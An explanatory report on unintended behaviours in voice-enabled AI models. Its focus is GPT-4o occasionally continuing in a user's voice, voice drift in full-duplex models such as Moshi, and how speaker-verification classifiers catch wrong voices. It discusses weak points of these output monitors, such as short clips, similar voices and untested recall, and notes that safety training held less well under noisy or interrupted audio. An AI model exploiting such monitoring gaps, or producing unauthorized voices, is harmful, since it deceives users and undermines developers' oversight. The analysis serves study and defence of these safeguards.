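# Unexpected behaviours in AI models that gain speech, images or video, and how testing finds them before release

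## How a model hears and speaks

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, began as text systems, which take in writing and continue it. Developers have since extended them to speech, images and video. Researchers call each kind of input or output a modality. A new modality gives a model an ability its developers wanted, such as spoken conversation, but it sometimes also produces behaviour that nobody designed. The best-documented case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's tests and risks, describes rare instances in which GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

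A model that receives only text could not have done this, because text does not record how the speaker sounded. Whether a voice assistant can do it depends on how much of the sound reaches the language model, and that amount has changed twice in a few years.

### Three designs for a voice assistant

The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, in which three models ran in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply to the transcript, and text-to-speech (TTS) software read the reply aloud. Siri and Alexa started with a similar chain, but with simpler language software in the middle. In *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), its announcement of the newer model, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 in this arrangement could not observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and could not produce laughter, singing or emotion. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024),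 a paper on a speech model from the laboratory Kyutai, adds accent to the information lost. The transcript also omits the speaker's identity unless the words reveal it, so a frightened child and a bored adult who speak the same sentence produce the same transcript. The TTS software determines how the reply sounds, and the language model cannot change the voice.

The chain was also slow. OpenAI reported that replies took 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. People in conversation respond after about a quarter of a second.

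GPT-4o replaced the chain with a speech-to-speech model, which takes in sound and produces sound without a separate transcription step. OpenAI trained one neural network on text, images and audio together, and the average response time fell to 0.32 seconds. The network receives an encoded form of the sound itself, so tone, accent, the speaker's identity and background noise are all potentially available to it. Whether it uses them depends on its training. The network also generates the assistant's voice, which a separate program used to produce. OpenAI permitted only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors, and had to train the model to keep to them.

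Conversation with GPT-4o still went in turns. The system treated silence as the end of the user's turn, so a pause for thought or a passing noise could trigger a reply at the wrong moment (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). Earlier cascaded systems also waited for silence. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts their usual threshold at about 300 milliseconds, which worked acceptably for short commands but badly for most other talk.

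GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, does not take turns with the user. It is a full-duplex model, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. Many times per second, it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. Sound now reaches the model while it is talking, including the user's "mhm", a mid-sentence objection, or a remark to somebody else in the room. Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that people talk over one another for 10 to 20 percent of spoken time.

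GPT-Live, however, passes harder questions to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes the version for outside developers, in which the background model is a text model. The cascade's bottleneck presumably returns for those questions, since the text model receives the speaker's words without the voice.

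Kyutai's Moshi could already hold a full-duplex conversation in 2024, so OpenAI did not invent the design. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* mentions a similar open model from Nvidia, PersonaPlex. OpenAI made a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, available to developers on 19 November 2026, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). Lu and colleagues found more than a dozen recent systems presented as full-duplex. In some of them, a separate controller detects interruptions and stops the speech, while the language model itself handles one side of the conversation at a time, so the label alone does not show what reaches the model.

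### From sound to tokens and back

A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. Such a model can speak once sound is also represented as a sequence of tokens.

A program called a codec, short for coder-decoder, does the conversion. OpenAI describes GPT-4o in its system card as autoregressive, meaning that it generates each piece from the pieces before it, but does not name a codec. Kyutai has published its own codec, Mimi, in full, so Mimi is the better example.

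1. A digital recording for Mimi consists of 24,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. The codec cuts this into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 1,920 measurements each, which makes 12.5 frames per second.

2. A neural network, the encoder, condenses each frame into a list of 512 numbers.

3. The codec then approximates that list with entries from codebooks, which are fixed tables of 2,048 typical patterns. The position of the chosen entry in its table is an audio token. A single entry would give a very crude copy, so Mimi uses eight codebooks and produces eight tokens per frame.

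4. The language model receives these tokens and predicts the ones that should come next.

5. A decoder, built as the mirror image of the encoder, adds up the eight entries for each predicted frame and turns the result into 80 milliseconds of sound.

Défossez and colleagues trained the codebook for one of the eight tokens to imitate the output of WavLM, an existing model of speech, so that token mostly tracks what the speaker is saying. The other seven carry acoustic detail. The first of these represents the available pattern closest to the sound, and each later one represents the pattern closest to the remaining error, so each correction is finer than the last.

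Ten seconds of speech, an example Lu and colleagues also use, becomes 125 frames at the codec's rate of 12.5 frames per second, and 1,000 tokens at eight tokens per frame. English speech comes to about three or four text tokens per second, so the transcript needs only 30 to 40 tokens. The spoken version is roughly 25 to 33 times as long. The amount of data differs nearly as much. Each audio token is one of 2,048 entries and takes 11 bits, so the sound takes 11,000 bits. Each text token is one of the 32,000 pieces in Moshi's vocabulary and takes about 15 bits, so the transcript takes at most 600. Of the 1,000 audio tokens, 875 are acoustic and describe pitch, timbre, manner of speaking and room noise, which a transcript doesn't record.

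Five minutes of sound, laid out as a single sequence, would take 30,000 tokens, or 100 predictions per second, which Défossez and colleagues judged too many for live conversation. They split the work between two networks. A large one runs once per frame and summarises everything so far, and a much smaller one then picks the tokens for that frame one after another, with the acoustic tokens lagging a frame or so behind the content. The model also predicts a piece of text for its own speech before it predicts the audio tokens. The researchers call this Inner Monologue, and it noticeably improved the quality of what the model said.

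Moshi is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, because it keeps two such streams, one for its own speech and one for the user's. During training, the model learns to predict both. In use, the software replaces the predictions for the user's stream with the real incoming sound. No marker separates the turns, and while Moshi is not speaking, it generates tokens that decode into near-silence.

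Speech models differ in how much of a voice their tokens preserve. According to Lu and colleagues, the speech units developed around 2020 and 2021 kept the words but lost the speaker's identity and prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. Codecs designed for compression then preserved the sound faithfully, but language models had trouble learning language from their tokens. Mimi belongs to a later generation that combines the two approaches. Some recent systems, such as SALMONN-omni (2026), pass the model lists of continuous numbers instead of tokens, which keeps even more acoustic detail. A speech-to-speech model can therefore be barely able to tell who is talking if its developers chose a representation that omits this information. Mimi's general scheme is still in use. *An LLM Is All You Need* (November 2026) uses a smaller version of Moshi's architecture, again with eight codebooks.

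### Behaviour that nobody specified

In a cascade, each part has a narrow task, so an engineer can say fairly completely what the transcriber, for example, should output. A network that learns to predict sound has no such narrow task. Kyutai trained Moshi on 7 million hours of recordings, mostly of English speech, and the model could learn anything that recurs in them, whether or not anyone wants it in the product. Défossez and colleagues present it as a strength that Moshi can generate an arbitrary range of emotions, voices and acoustic conditions. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it admitted that it was "just scratching the surface" of what the model could do and where it would fail.

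In this report, an emergent behaviour is something a model does that its developers neither intended nor specified, and that people notice only when they use or test it. Researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that appear as models grow larger, which is a separate subject. The GPT-4o system card gives examples of three different kinds of behaviour that fit or nearly fit this definition.

One kind of unexpected behaviour is a capability the developer did not intend. OpenAI wanted its model to speak in a few approved voices, but the model could also produce others, including the user's.

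A trained rule can also fail in a new modality. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and hope for safety transfer, meaning that safe behaviour learned in text will hold in speech. It largely did for GPT-4o, but OpenAI also saw anecdotal evidence that the model's safety training held less well when the incoming audio was poor, noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted the model mid-reply. Written tests could hardly have found this, because typed prompts don't have these audio problems.

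The remaining case is a new effect on the user. The model may behave exactly as its developers intended while people respond to its humanlike voice in unexpected ways. During early testing, OpenAI observed users speaking to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." The company considered these instances benign but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. The unplanned behaviour is the person's, but it is worth counting because anyone deciding whether to release the model would miss it by testing only the model's outputs.

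These categories can overlap. Testers got GPT-4o to repeat false information aloud, a weakness already familiar from text, and some worried that an emphatic voice would make the falsehoods more convincing. The categories are still useful because each calls for a different way of looking. Testers can check whether a trained rule holds in speech by repeating written tests aloud, preferably with some noise added. Effects on users take time and real users to observe. A capability nobody asked for won't be on any list of things to test, so someone has to come across it.

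Developers usually look for harmful or unexpected behaviour through red teaming, in which people probe a model, ideally before the public can use it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI enlisted more than 100 external testers who together spoke 45 languages.

Some unexpected behaviour will remain after testing and further training, so developers add an output classifier, a separate model that checks what the main model produces and can block it. In speech, these checks have to happen during the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that checks both the user's input and the model's output, and can interrupt a reply or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

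Much of the public evidence about GPT-4o's voice comes from its system card, the report OpenAI published in August 2024 on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. This evidence calls for some caution because, although the red teamers came from outside, OpenAI turned their findings into measurements, ran its own evaluations of the voice safeguards, and decided what to publish.

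## Why a model starts speaking in the user's voice

OpenAI published a recording of one such incident. A red teamer is talking with GPT-4o when the model shouts "No!" and then, according to OpenAI's caption, continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. OpenAI calls the imitation unintentional.

In the text accompanying the recording, OpenAI reports "rare instances" of this during testing. It gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of conversations, so the rate can't be calculated. Testers used several versions of the model between March and June 2024, and OpenAI does not say which one is in the recording. OpenAI still listed the problem as a weakness of the released model, and relied on a separate classifier to end the conversation if the model spoke in the wrong voice.

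The only clue to a cause is in a footnote, where OpenAI says it correlated some of the instances with short, often inaudible voice messages. Users tend to produce these in noisy surroundings, such as a car, or when they cough. OpenAI adds that spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones and that spoken turns more often reach the model cut short or malformed. The recording and the footnote are in the web version of the system card but not in the PDF version's section on voice generation.

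The footnote reports only a correlation in "some instances" and does not mention the recording, so it doesn't establish that noise set off the shout. OpenAI also doesn't explain how a cough could lead a model to imitate someone's voice. The explanation below is an inference from how such models work and from experiments on other systems.

### Continuing a voice

Training a speech model of this kind raises p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability the model gives to the actual next token in a recording, given all the tokens before it. When someone is talking, the next 80 milliseconds almost always come from the same person in the same room. A model that ignored the voice so far would have to spread its predictions over every voice in its training data, which would make them less accurate. Therefore, although nobody sets this as a goal, training rewards the model for keeping the speaker's voice.

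Well before GPT-4o, researchers had shown that a speech model can continue in a person's voice after a few seconds of audio. In *AudioLM* (2022), Borsos, Marinier and colleagues at Google trained a model on recorded speech without transcripts. Given a few seconds of speech from a person who was not in the training data, it produced more speech that was plausible in grammar and meaning and kept that person's voice and prosody. VALL-E, which Wang, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2023, applied the same tendency to text-to-speech. It takes a written sentence and a three-second voice sample, and generates the spoken sentence as if it continued the sample. After training on 60,000 hours of English speech, it could do this for speakers who were not in its training data, and could also preserve the sample's emotion and background acoustics. Neither system held conversations, so neither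 could mix up two speakers' turns.

Kyutai's researchers tested whether their model would reproduce its training data, which is an extreme form of continuation. They took the 16-second clip that recurred most often in the data and gave a version of the model the first three seconds. At an ordinary randomness setting, the model completed the clip exactly in 98.4 percent of attempts. When the software always chose the most probable token, the model did so every time. Without the three-second opening, it produced the clip in less than 0.2 percent of its generations. Removing repeated clips from the training data reduced the rate to zero, both with and without the opening. This memorisation is different from imitating a new speaker, but Défossez and colleagues point out that a speech model can reproduce pitch and tone along with the words.

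GPT-4o seems to get even its approved voice from a sample. OpenAI trained the model on ideal replies in the chosen voice and puts a recording of that voice in the system message, the hidden material that opens a conversation. The system card defines voice generation as an ability that includes producing a voice from a short clip, and OpenAI acknowledges using this ability for ChatGPT's own voices. But the conversation also contains the user's speech. After a few exchanges, the model could continue at least two voices, and the user's may be the longer and more recent sample.

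OpenAI's wording elsewhere in the card fits this account. The company tested its voice classifier partly on clips in which the model "used a voice from the prompt as part of its completion". In a language model, the prompt is the input and the completion is what the model adds to it. OpenAI does not say why the model chose the wrong voice from the prompt.

### Mistaking whose turn it is

There are two ways this could happen. The model might generate more of the user's turn, in which case the user's voice is the correct one to predict. Or it might generate its own reply and take the voice from the wrong sample. A small calculation helps to keep them apart. Let *q* be the probability, given the audio so far, that the user is still talking, and let *b* be the probability that the model uses the user's voice in a turn that is clearly its own. If a continuation of the user's turn is always in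 the user's voice, the chance of hearing that voice is

P = q + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* and *b* are both one in 100,000 after a complete, clearly spoken question, so P is about two in 100,000. If the user's next turn is a cough and half a word, *q* might rise to one in 100. P then also rises to about one in 100, roughly 500 times its earlier value, although the model's tendency to pick the wrong sample hasn't changed.

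Training on replies in the approved voice should reduce *b*. It would reduce *q* in the difficult cases only if the training examples included coughs, silence and sentences that stop in the middle. This could explain why the behaviour was rare, survived training and was associated with short, inaudible messages. A cough contains almost no words to answer and little sign that the speaker has finished.

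The software around the model could make matters worse. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani explain that earlier voice systems relied on turn detectors, small programs that guessed when the user had finished speaking. A detector that guessed too early cut the user off. A model that receives "I was going to ask whether" and has to produce sound next is in much the same position as AudioLM when it is given a few seconds of speech. The most natural continuation is the rest of the sentence, in the same voice. Uberti and Malkani discuss early guesses as a problem of politeness and timing, so the link to voice imitation is an inference.

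Text models can make the same mistake less conspicuously. If a model that has learned only to continue documents is given a chat transcript, it will write the assistant's reply and then often the user's next message, because that is what usually follows. Developers train chat models to end each reply with a special marker, and the software stops when the marker appears. If the model fails to produce it, an invented message from the user may appear on the screen, perhaps with the user's spelling habits. Most people would take this for a formatting error. In a speech-to-speech model, an invented line from the user would also include acoustic tokens, so it would have a pitch, a timbre and an accent.

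In a written transcript, a name or marker separates the speakers, and a text model that writes the user's next line usually writes the label too. OpenAI's card doesn't describe how GPT-4o marks turns in sound, so it's unclear how strong the corresponding signal was and how far the comparison with text holds.

Once the model has switched to the user's voice, it probably keeps using it, because its own output becomes part of the sequence it continues. At the frame rate of Kyutai's codec, two seconds of speech in the user's voice would add 25 frames, each making another frame in that voice more likely. (OpenAI doesn't give a frame rate for GPT-4o in the card.) People rarely change voices mid-sentence, so the training data would contain few examples of a speaker changing back.

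The shout may belong to the same pattern. In recordings of real conversations, a "No!" in the middle of someone's sentence often comes from the other person, who then keeps talking. If GPT-4o produced the word for an unrelated reason, such as an unlucky random choice, the most likely next sound might have been the other speaker's voice. This is speculation about a single clip, but it would explain why the shout came before the change of voice, without assuming that the model intended to mimic the user.

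Someone with access to GPT-4o without its classifier could test these explanations. They could cut off the same spoken question at different points, add coughs or traffic noise, and record both the words and the voice of each reply. If the model had mistaken whose turn it was, the words should be something the user might have said. An ordinary assistant's answer in the user's voice would suggest that the model had copied the wrong voice sample. The testers could also give the user one voice at the start and another later, to see whether the model copies the most recent one.

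### How often Moshi sounded like the other speaker

Défossez and colleagues at Kyutai measured how often their speech model, Moshi, adopted the other speaker's voice. In the Moshi paper, which appeared two months after OpenAI's system card, they used OpenAI's term for this, "unauthorized voice generation". They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second, synthetic speaker. They then used a speaker-verification model, a large version of WavLM, to convert each segment of Moshi's speech into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a voice sounds.

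The researchers compared each embedding with those of Moshi's first segment and the other speaker's first segment in the same conversation. They used cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. They excluded segments that began in the first 15 seconds to avoid comparing Moshi's opening turn with itself. Of the remaining 10,382 segments, 10,249 were closer to Moshi's first segment and 133 (1.3 percent) were closer to the other speaker's, which is about one for every 45 minutes of conversation.

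Défossez and colleagues also checked whether Moshi's voice changed over the course of a conversation. Among segments starting 20 to 25 seconds in, 98.4 percent were closer to Moshi's voice. In each of the next four five-second groups, which had roughly 2,000 segments each, the share was between 99.1 and 99.3 percent. They concluded that the voice did not drift, and that using one consistent voice for Moshi in the last stage of training was enough to make it robust.

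"Enough" is a generous word for a product that many people use. If all 133 segments were audible imitations, one in 78 would be a frequent fault, but the test can't establish that they were. It only measures which of two references a segment is closer to, so a short or unclear segment may be narrowly misclassified, especially if the two voices were already similar. Défossez and colleagues report no listening test of the 133 segments and no error rate for the verification model on these voices. The test would also miss a change from Moshi's voice to a third person's if the segment remained closer to Moshi's reference.

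The conditions were also favourable. The other speaker was synthetic, and the researchers do not describe adding the coughs, traffic or broken-off messages listed in OpenAI's footnote. The 1.3 percent therefore applies to Moshi under one protocol and cannot be used as the number missing from OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

### Voices that drift over ten minutes

The Moshi result on drift covers less than a minute of conversation. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four publicly available models, Moshi, Nvidia's PersonaPlex, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat, in ten-minute conversations. Each model held 90 conversations in English about everyday subjects such as cooking or house plants. A language model connected to speech software played the user and reacted to what the tested model said.

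The researchers again used speaker embeddings, this time to compare the model's voice in each minute with its voice in the first minute of the same conversation. The table gives the average similarity, with the number of conversations averaged in parentheses.

| Model | Minute 1–2 | Minute 4–5 | Minute 7–8 | Last minute with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 (87) | 0.762 (82) | 0.764 (65) | 0.734 (27), minute 9–10 |
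| Moshi | 0.682 (67) | 0.643 (58) | 0.590 (43) | 0.560 (11), minute 8–9 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 (84) | 0.636 (84) | 0.327 (78) | 0.284 (49), minute 9–10 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 (89) | 0.804 (82) | 0.688 (77) | 0.234 (12), minute 9–10 |

Three of the voices clearly changed, but Kim and colleagues measured only the distance from each model's own first minute, so the voices may not have moved towards the user's. For PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat, much of the late change looks like a general breakdown, which would make a voice differ from the original without making it resemble anyone else's. In the final minute, transcripts of their speech had error rates of about 98 percent against the text the models had generated for themselves, and some of the output was no longer recognisable as words.

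Moshi's case is harder to dismiss as breakdown. Up to the eighth minute, its speech matched its text almost perfectly, with error rates of around 2 percent, while the similarity of its voice fell from 0.682 to 0.590. The later figures are less reliable, because fewer conversations still contained enough speech to measure, and those may not have been typical. The finding is compatible with Kyutai's own, because a voice can move gradually away from its starting point and still be closer to it than to the other speaker.

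PersonaPlex's voice may decline because the model keeps only about four minutes of conversation in its working memory and discards older material. Its similarity score fell by 0.035 between the second and fourth minutes, then by 0.371 over the next four. After the fourth minute, the model presumably no longer has access to its own opening and has to base its voice on more recent speech, which may already have drifted. Kim and colleagues do not test this explanation for the voice, and the quality of PersonaPlex's answers was falling over the same period, so the two changes may have a common cause. Raon-SpeechChat, which has no such memory limit, also deteriorated, but later.

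Kim and colleagues' attempt at a remedy provides more evidence that the stored conversation matters. They trained three of the models to make the same predictions in a long conversation as in a short, fresh one that began with a summary. They then added a new form of memory, which keeps the opening instructions and about ten seconds of recent conversation in full and condenses each older second into a single token. In minutes eight to ten, these changes raised PersonaPlex's similarity from 0.337 to 0.617 and Raon-SpeechChat's from 0.520 to 0.802.

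The difference was larger still at 18 to 20 minutes, well beyond the length of the training conversations. With the additional training alone, similarity dropped to 0.158 for PersonaPlex and 0.148 for Raon-SpeechChat, compared with 0.579 and 0.767 when the condensed memory was added. The condensed memory discards most of the user's older audio along with the model's, so the result is consistent with the model's voice being pulled towards the user's. It is equally consistent with long histories being difficult to process, which is the explanation Kim and colleagues prefer. Also comparing each segment with the user's voice, as Kyutai did, could distinguish between the two explanations.

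The simulated user in the main experiment was unusually polite. It waited for the model to finish, stopped talking when interrupted and never said "mhm" while the model was talking. Kim and colleagues also ran a test in which OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 played the user and made interruptions and brief interjections. Their conclusions largely held.

### Whether separate streams solve the problem

Moshi and PersonaPlex receive the user's sound in a separate stream. If imitation comes from mistaking whose turn it is, this should help a great deal. The model doesn't have to infer who is speaking from the sound alone, and the space for its reply doesn't directly follow a sentence the user leaves unfinished. The *q* in the earlier calculation should therefore be small, even after a cough.

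The model processes both voices together, even though they have separate streams. *RetroThinker* (2026), a paper on adding a form of reasoning to such systems, describes how Moshi's main network takes in the user's audio, Moshi's text and Moshi's audio together at every step. The user's voice can therefore influence the internal state from which Moshi generates its own. Moshi also learned to continue voices during large-scale training on ordinary audio, before its developers trained it on conversations in separate streams, which taught it to keep to its own stream.

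*Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) provides direct evidence that the user's voice remains in that internal state. The researchers attached a speaker-recognition network to two full-duplex models and tested whether it could identify the user from the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the recogniser is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject speakers equally often. Guessing would give 50 percent. The rate was 28.5 percent for SALM-Duplex and 6.4 percent for Moshi, and the researchers describe the Moshi result as near-perfect identification.

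The gap between the two models probably comes from how they encode audio. SALM-Duplex uses an encoder developed for speech recognition, a task in which the speaker's identity is mostly unhelpful, whereas seven of Moshi's eight tokens per frame carry acoustic detail. A model whose hidden states contain a recognisable voice could imitate that voice, but it may use the information only to follow the conversation. The experiment did not examine the models' output voices, so it does not show whether imitation occurs.

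These results suggest that separate streams make imitation rarer but do not fully remove its cause. Nobody has measured how much rarer. That would require testing two versions of the same model, one with a shared sequence and one with separate streams, on the same coughs, noise and interrupted sentences. There is no turn-based model's figure to compare with Moshi's 1.3 percent, and GPT-4o differs from Moshi in too many other ways for OpenAI's "rare instances" to be a fair comparison.

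OpenAI's newer design removes one suspected trigger. According to Uberti and Malkani, GPT-Live has no turn detector in the path of the audio, so a small program can no longer cut the user off and pass the fragment to the model as a finished turn. The model can still misjudge who should be speaking, and a full-duplex model has to make that judgement continually.

A more thorough solution would be to keep the user's real voice from reaching the model. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* evaluates two ways to protect privacy by disguising the voice as the sound streams in. A model that received only the disguised voice could still copy it by mistake, but the user would hear a stranger's voice. The disguise could also remove information that developers wanted the model to hear, such as accent and tone of voice.

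## How the wrong voice is detected and stopped

To keep GPT-4o from speaking in the user's voice, OpenAI trained the model to reply in an approved voice and ran a separate classifier on the audio as the model produced it.

### Training on a preset voice

The voice training was part of post-training, when developers turn a model that has learned to continue recordings into an assistant. The ideal replies always matched the voice sample in the system message, while OpenAI used diverse voices for the users. The model could therefore predict the replies well only by using the voice from the system message.

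This makes other voices unlikely but still possible, especially in situations that the examples don't cover. The method also teaches the model to copy whichever voice sample it finds in the system message, so OpenAI must keep control of that message to limit the model to preset voices.

### A separate check on the sound

Most of OpenAI's output checks for GPT-4o worked on transcripts. These checks can't detect imitation, because a transcript doesn't record the voice. OpenAI lists an unexpected voice among the things that scoring the text can miss. Its voice classifier therefore checks the audio as the model generates it.

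OpenAI describes the classifier both as detecting any voice that is not on the approved list and as blocking output when the speaker doesn't match the preset voice chosen for the conversation. The second description is stricter, because it would also stop a switch from one approved voice to another. It is probably the accurate one, since OpenAI counted clips in other system voices as deviations in its tests.

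The company has not published the classifier's design, but a footnote calls it the "speaker match classifier", which suggests that it uses speaker verification, an established technique for deciding whether a recording comes from a particular person. A general model that understands both speech and text would be a poor substitute. *SpeakerSleuth* (2026) tested such models on 1,818 examples of dialogue and found that they missed even a switch between a man's and a woman's voice when the conversation itself made sense.

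### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification starts by cutting the sound into short, overlapping slices. *DAME* (Jung, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung, describes a set-up in which each slice lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds. The software represents each slice as 80 numbers, which give the energy in different frequency bands. A neural network then looks for patterns in these numbers and combines what it finds across the whole clip into a speaker embedding. ECAPA-TDNN, a popular network for this task, produces an embedding of 192 numbers.

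The network learns from labelled recordings of many people. A common training set, VoxCeleb2, contains about a million clips from 5,994 speakers. Training moves the embeddings of clips from the same person closer together and those from different people further apart. If this works, the network can also compare speakers who are not in the training data, and researchers test it on such speakers.

To compare two embeddings **a** and **b**, the software usually calculates their cosine similarity:

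cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

Here ‖**a**‖ is the length of the arrow that the list represents, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 24/25, or 0.96, for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Multiplying a list by a positive number doesn't change the result, because only its direction counts.

The software then compares the similarity with a threshold, as in *Short-Segment Speaker Verification with Pre-trained Models and Multi-Resolution Encoder* (2025). At or above the threshold, it treats the two voices as the same. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025) provides a public example of a check on generated speech. Its tool for creating artificial conversations compares consecutive lines by the same character and, by default, flags the voice as inconsistent if the similarity is below 0.9.

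A threshold of 0.9 would be useless in some other systems. In Kim and colleagues' ten-minute conversations, all four models averaged below 0.9 by the second minute, before any voice had drifted far. Different embedding models spread their scores differently, so developers have to choose a threshold for their own model and kind of audio.

### Deciding early or deciding correctly

A voice check can flag the correct voice by mistake or miss a wrong one. Raising the similarity threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

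*Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) gives an idea of how often a system rejects the right speaker on a difficult test, in which the speakers have the same gender and nationality. At a threshold that let a different speaker through once in 1,000 comparisons, a conventional network rejected the right speaker 13.4 percent of the time. At a stricter threshold, which let a different speaker through once in 10,000, the figure rose to 27.9 percent. OpenAI's classifier has an easier task, because it only has to recognise a few voices, which the company chose and can record for as long as it likes.

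The longer the classifier waits, the more speech it can judge, but the more of the wrong voice the user hears. *FineSpeaker* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much accuracy drops on short clips. The table gives equal error rates for ReDimNet-B4, which was the most accurate of the tested networks on full recordings.

| Length of clip | Standard test | Same gender and nationality |
|---|---|---|
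| Full recording | 0.57% | 1.46% |
| 2 seconds | 1.62% | 3.01% |
| 1 second | 4.17% | 6.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 11.25% | 14.55% |

Half a second is enough for one or two words, so a shouted "No!" could be over before there is enough audio to judge the voice reliably. A short clip contains only a few speech sounds, and the embedding depends heavily on which ones they are, so the same person saying "no" and "yes" may be mistaken for two people.

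Better training reduces errors on short clips but does not eliminate them. Yin and colleagues designed their own network for short clips and reduced the half-second error on the standard test to 9.1 percent. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), a standard model's error was 2.4 percent on three-second clips and 18.4 percent on one-second clips. Retraining on short clips reduced the one-second error to 10.3 percent, and adding an archive of voice features reduced it to 8.3 percent.

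A common way of improving results on long recordings can worsen results on short ones. When Jung and colleagues applied it to the network ECAPA-TDNN, the error on full recordings fell from 1.08 to 0.94 percent, but the error in comparing a one-second clip with a five-second reference rose from 4.84 to 5.67 percent. Anyone choosing a network for a live voice check should therefore look at its results on short clips first.

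Researchers who analyse finished recordings can avoid the problem. Kim and colleagues divided speech into three-second pieces and discarded any remainder shorter than two seconds. A live classifier cannot discard a one-second outburst, because that may be what it has to stop. A classifier that uses a three-second window also responds slowly to a change in the middle of a sentence, because one second after the change, two thirds of the window still contains the correct voice.

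If the system generates speech faster than it plays it, the classifier can check sound that the user has not yet heard. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-4o's safeguard worked this way. A full-duplex model such as Moshi generates speech at the same pace as the incoming sound, so holding its output back for two seconds would delay every reply by two seconds.

Frequent checks also create more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a classifier checks the voice once a second and wrongly rejects the correct voice in 0.1 percent of checks. In five minutes of speech it makes 300 checks, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Real errors tend to come in clusters, which lowers the figure, but false alarms can still end many conversations even when they are rare per check. The classifier could wait for several mismatches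 in a row, but it would then react later.

### Noise and similar voices

Noise makes short clips much harder to judge. Jung and colleagues also tested ECAPA-TDNN on VOiCES, a set of recordings made at a distance in noisy, echoing rooms. Its error on one-second clips was 18.5 percent, compared with 4.8 percent on the standard test. Training that included one-second clips lowered the VOiCES error to 16.3 percent. The network was trained mainly on other kinds of recordings, so part of the higher error comes from unfamiliar material.

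These figures probably overstate the problem for a classifier like OpenAI's, which checks the model's digital output before it reaches a loudspeaker, so traffic noise around the user doesn't interfere directly. Noise could still get into the output if the model copies it along with the user's voice, as VALL-E could do with the acoustics of its sample. But a noisy copy should sound even less like the clean preset voice and so be easier to catch. False alarms might be a bigger problem, because the correct voice sounds less like its reference when the model laughs, whispers or sings.

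More audio or a quieter room may not be enough to tell similar voices apart. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (2026) lists brothers, sisters and twins of the same gender as pairs that speaker verification can confuse, and warns that averages over millions of comparisons only summarise performance. A network can have a very low overall error rate and still fail regularly on a few pairs of people.

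GPT-4o's classifier might fail to detect an imitation of a user whose voice closely resembles the preset voice. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice conversation and dictation, so some of them must sound a lot like one of its voices. These users might not notice the imitation either, which probably makes these imitations less alarming than obvious ones.

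### OpenAI's figures for its classifier

OpenAI reports the precision and recall of the GPT-4o classifier. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of actual deviations that the classifier catches. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and recall was 1.0 in both cases. OpenAI also says its system catches "100% of meaningful deviations" from the system voice in internal tests. The test material included other system voices, cases in which GPT-4o had used a voice from the prompt as its own, and various recordings of people.

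OpenAI doesn't say how many deviations it tested, and without that number a perfect score means little. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent deviations is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 100 deviations would therefore be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent, and a perfect score on 1,000 with up to about 0.3 percent. These limits apply only to deviations like the ones in the test.

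"Meaningful" is also open to interpretation. If OpenAI excluded very short slips, or voices close to the preset one, it left out the cases that are hardest in verification research, and the near-perfect recall would be much less surprising. Recall also doesn't measure speed. A classifier that detects every imitation after two seconds has a recall of 1.0, even though users hear two seconds of each one. OpenAI gives no figure for the delay.

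The results for other languages come from a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken. OpenAI warns that the classifier's performance varies between languages, as data from red teamers had shown. The company acknowledges that more non-English conversations may end than necessary, and calls this a product quality problem. It doesn't explain the cause. The training data may be responsible, since the public dataset VoxCeleb consists mainly of English speech, but OpenAI has not said what data it used to train its own classifier.

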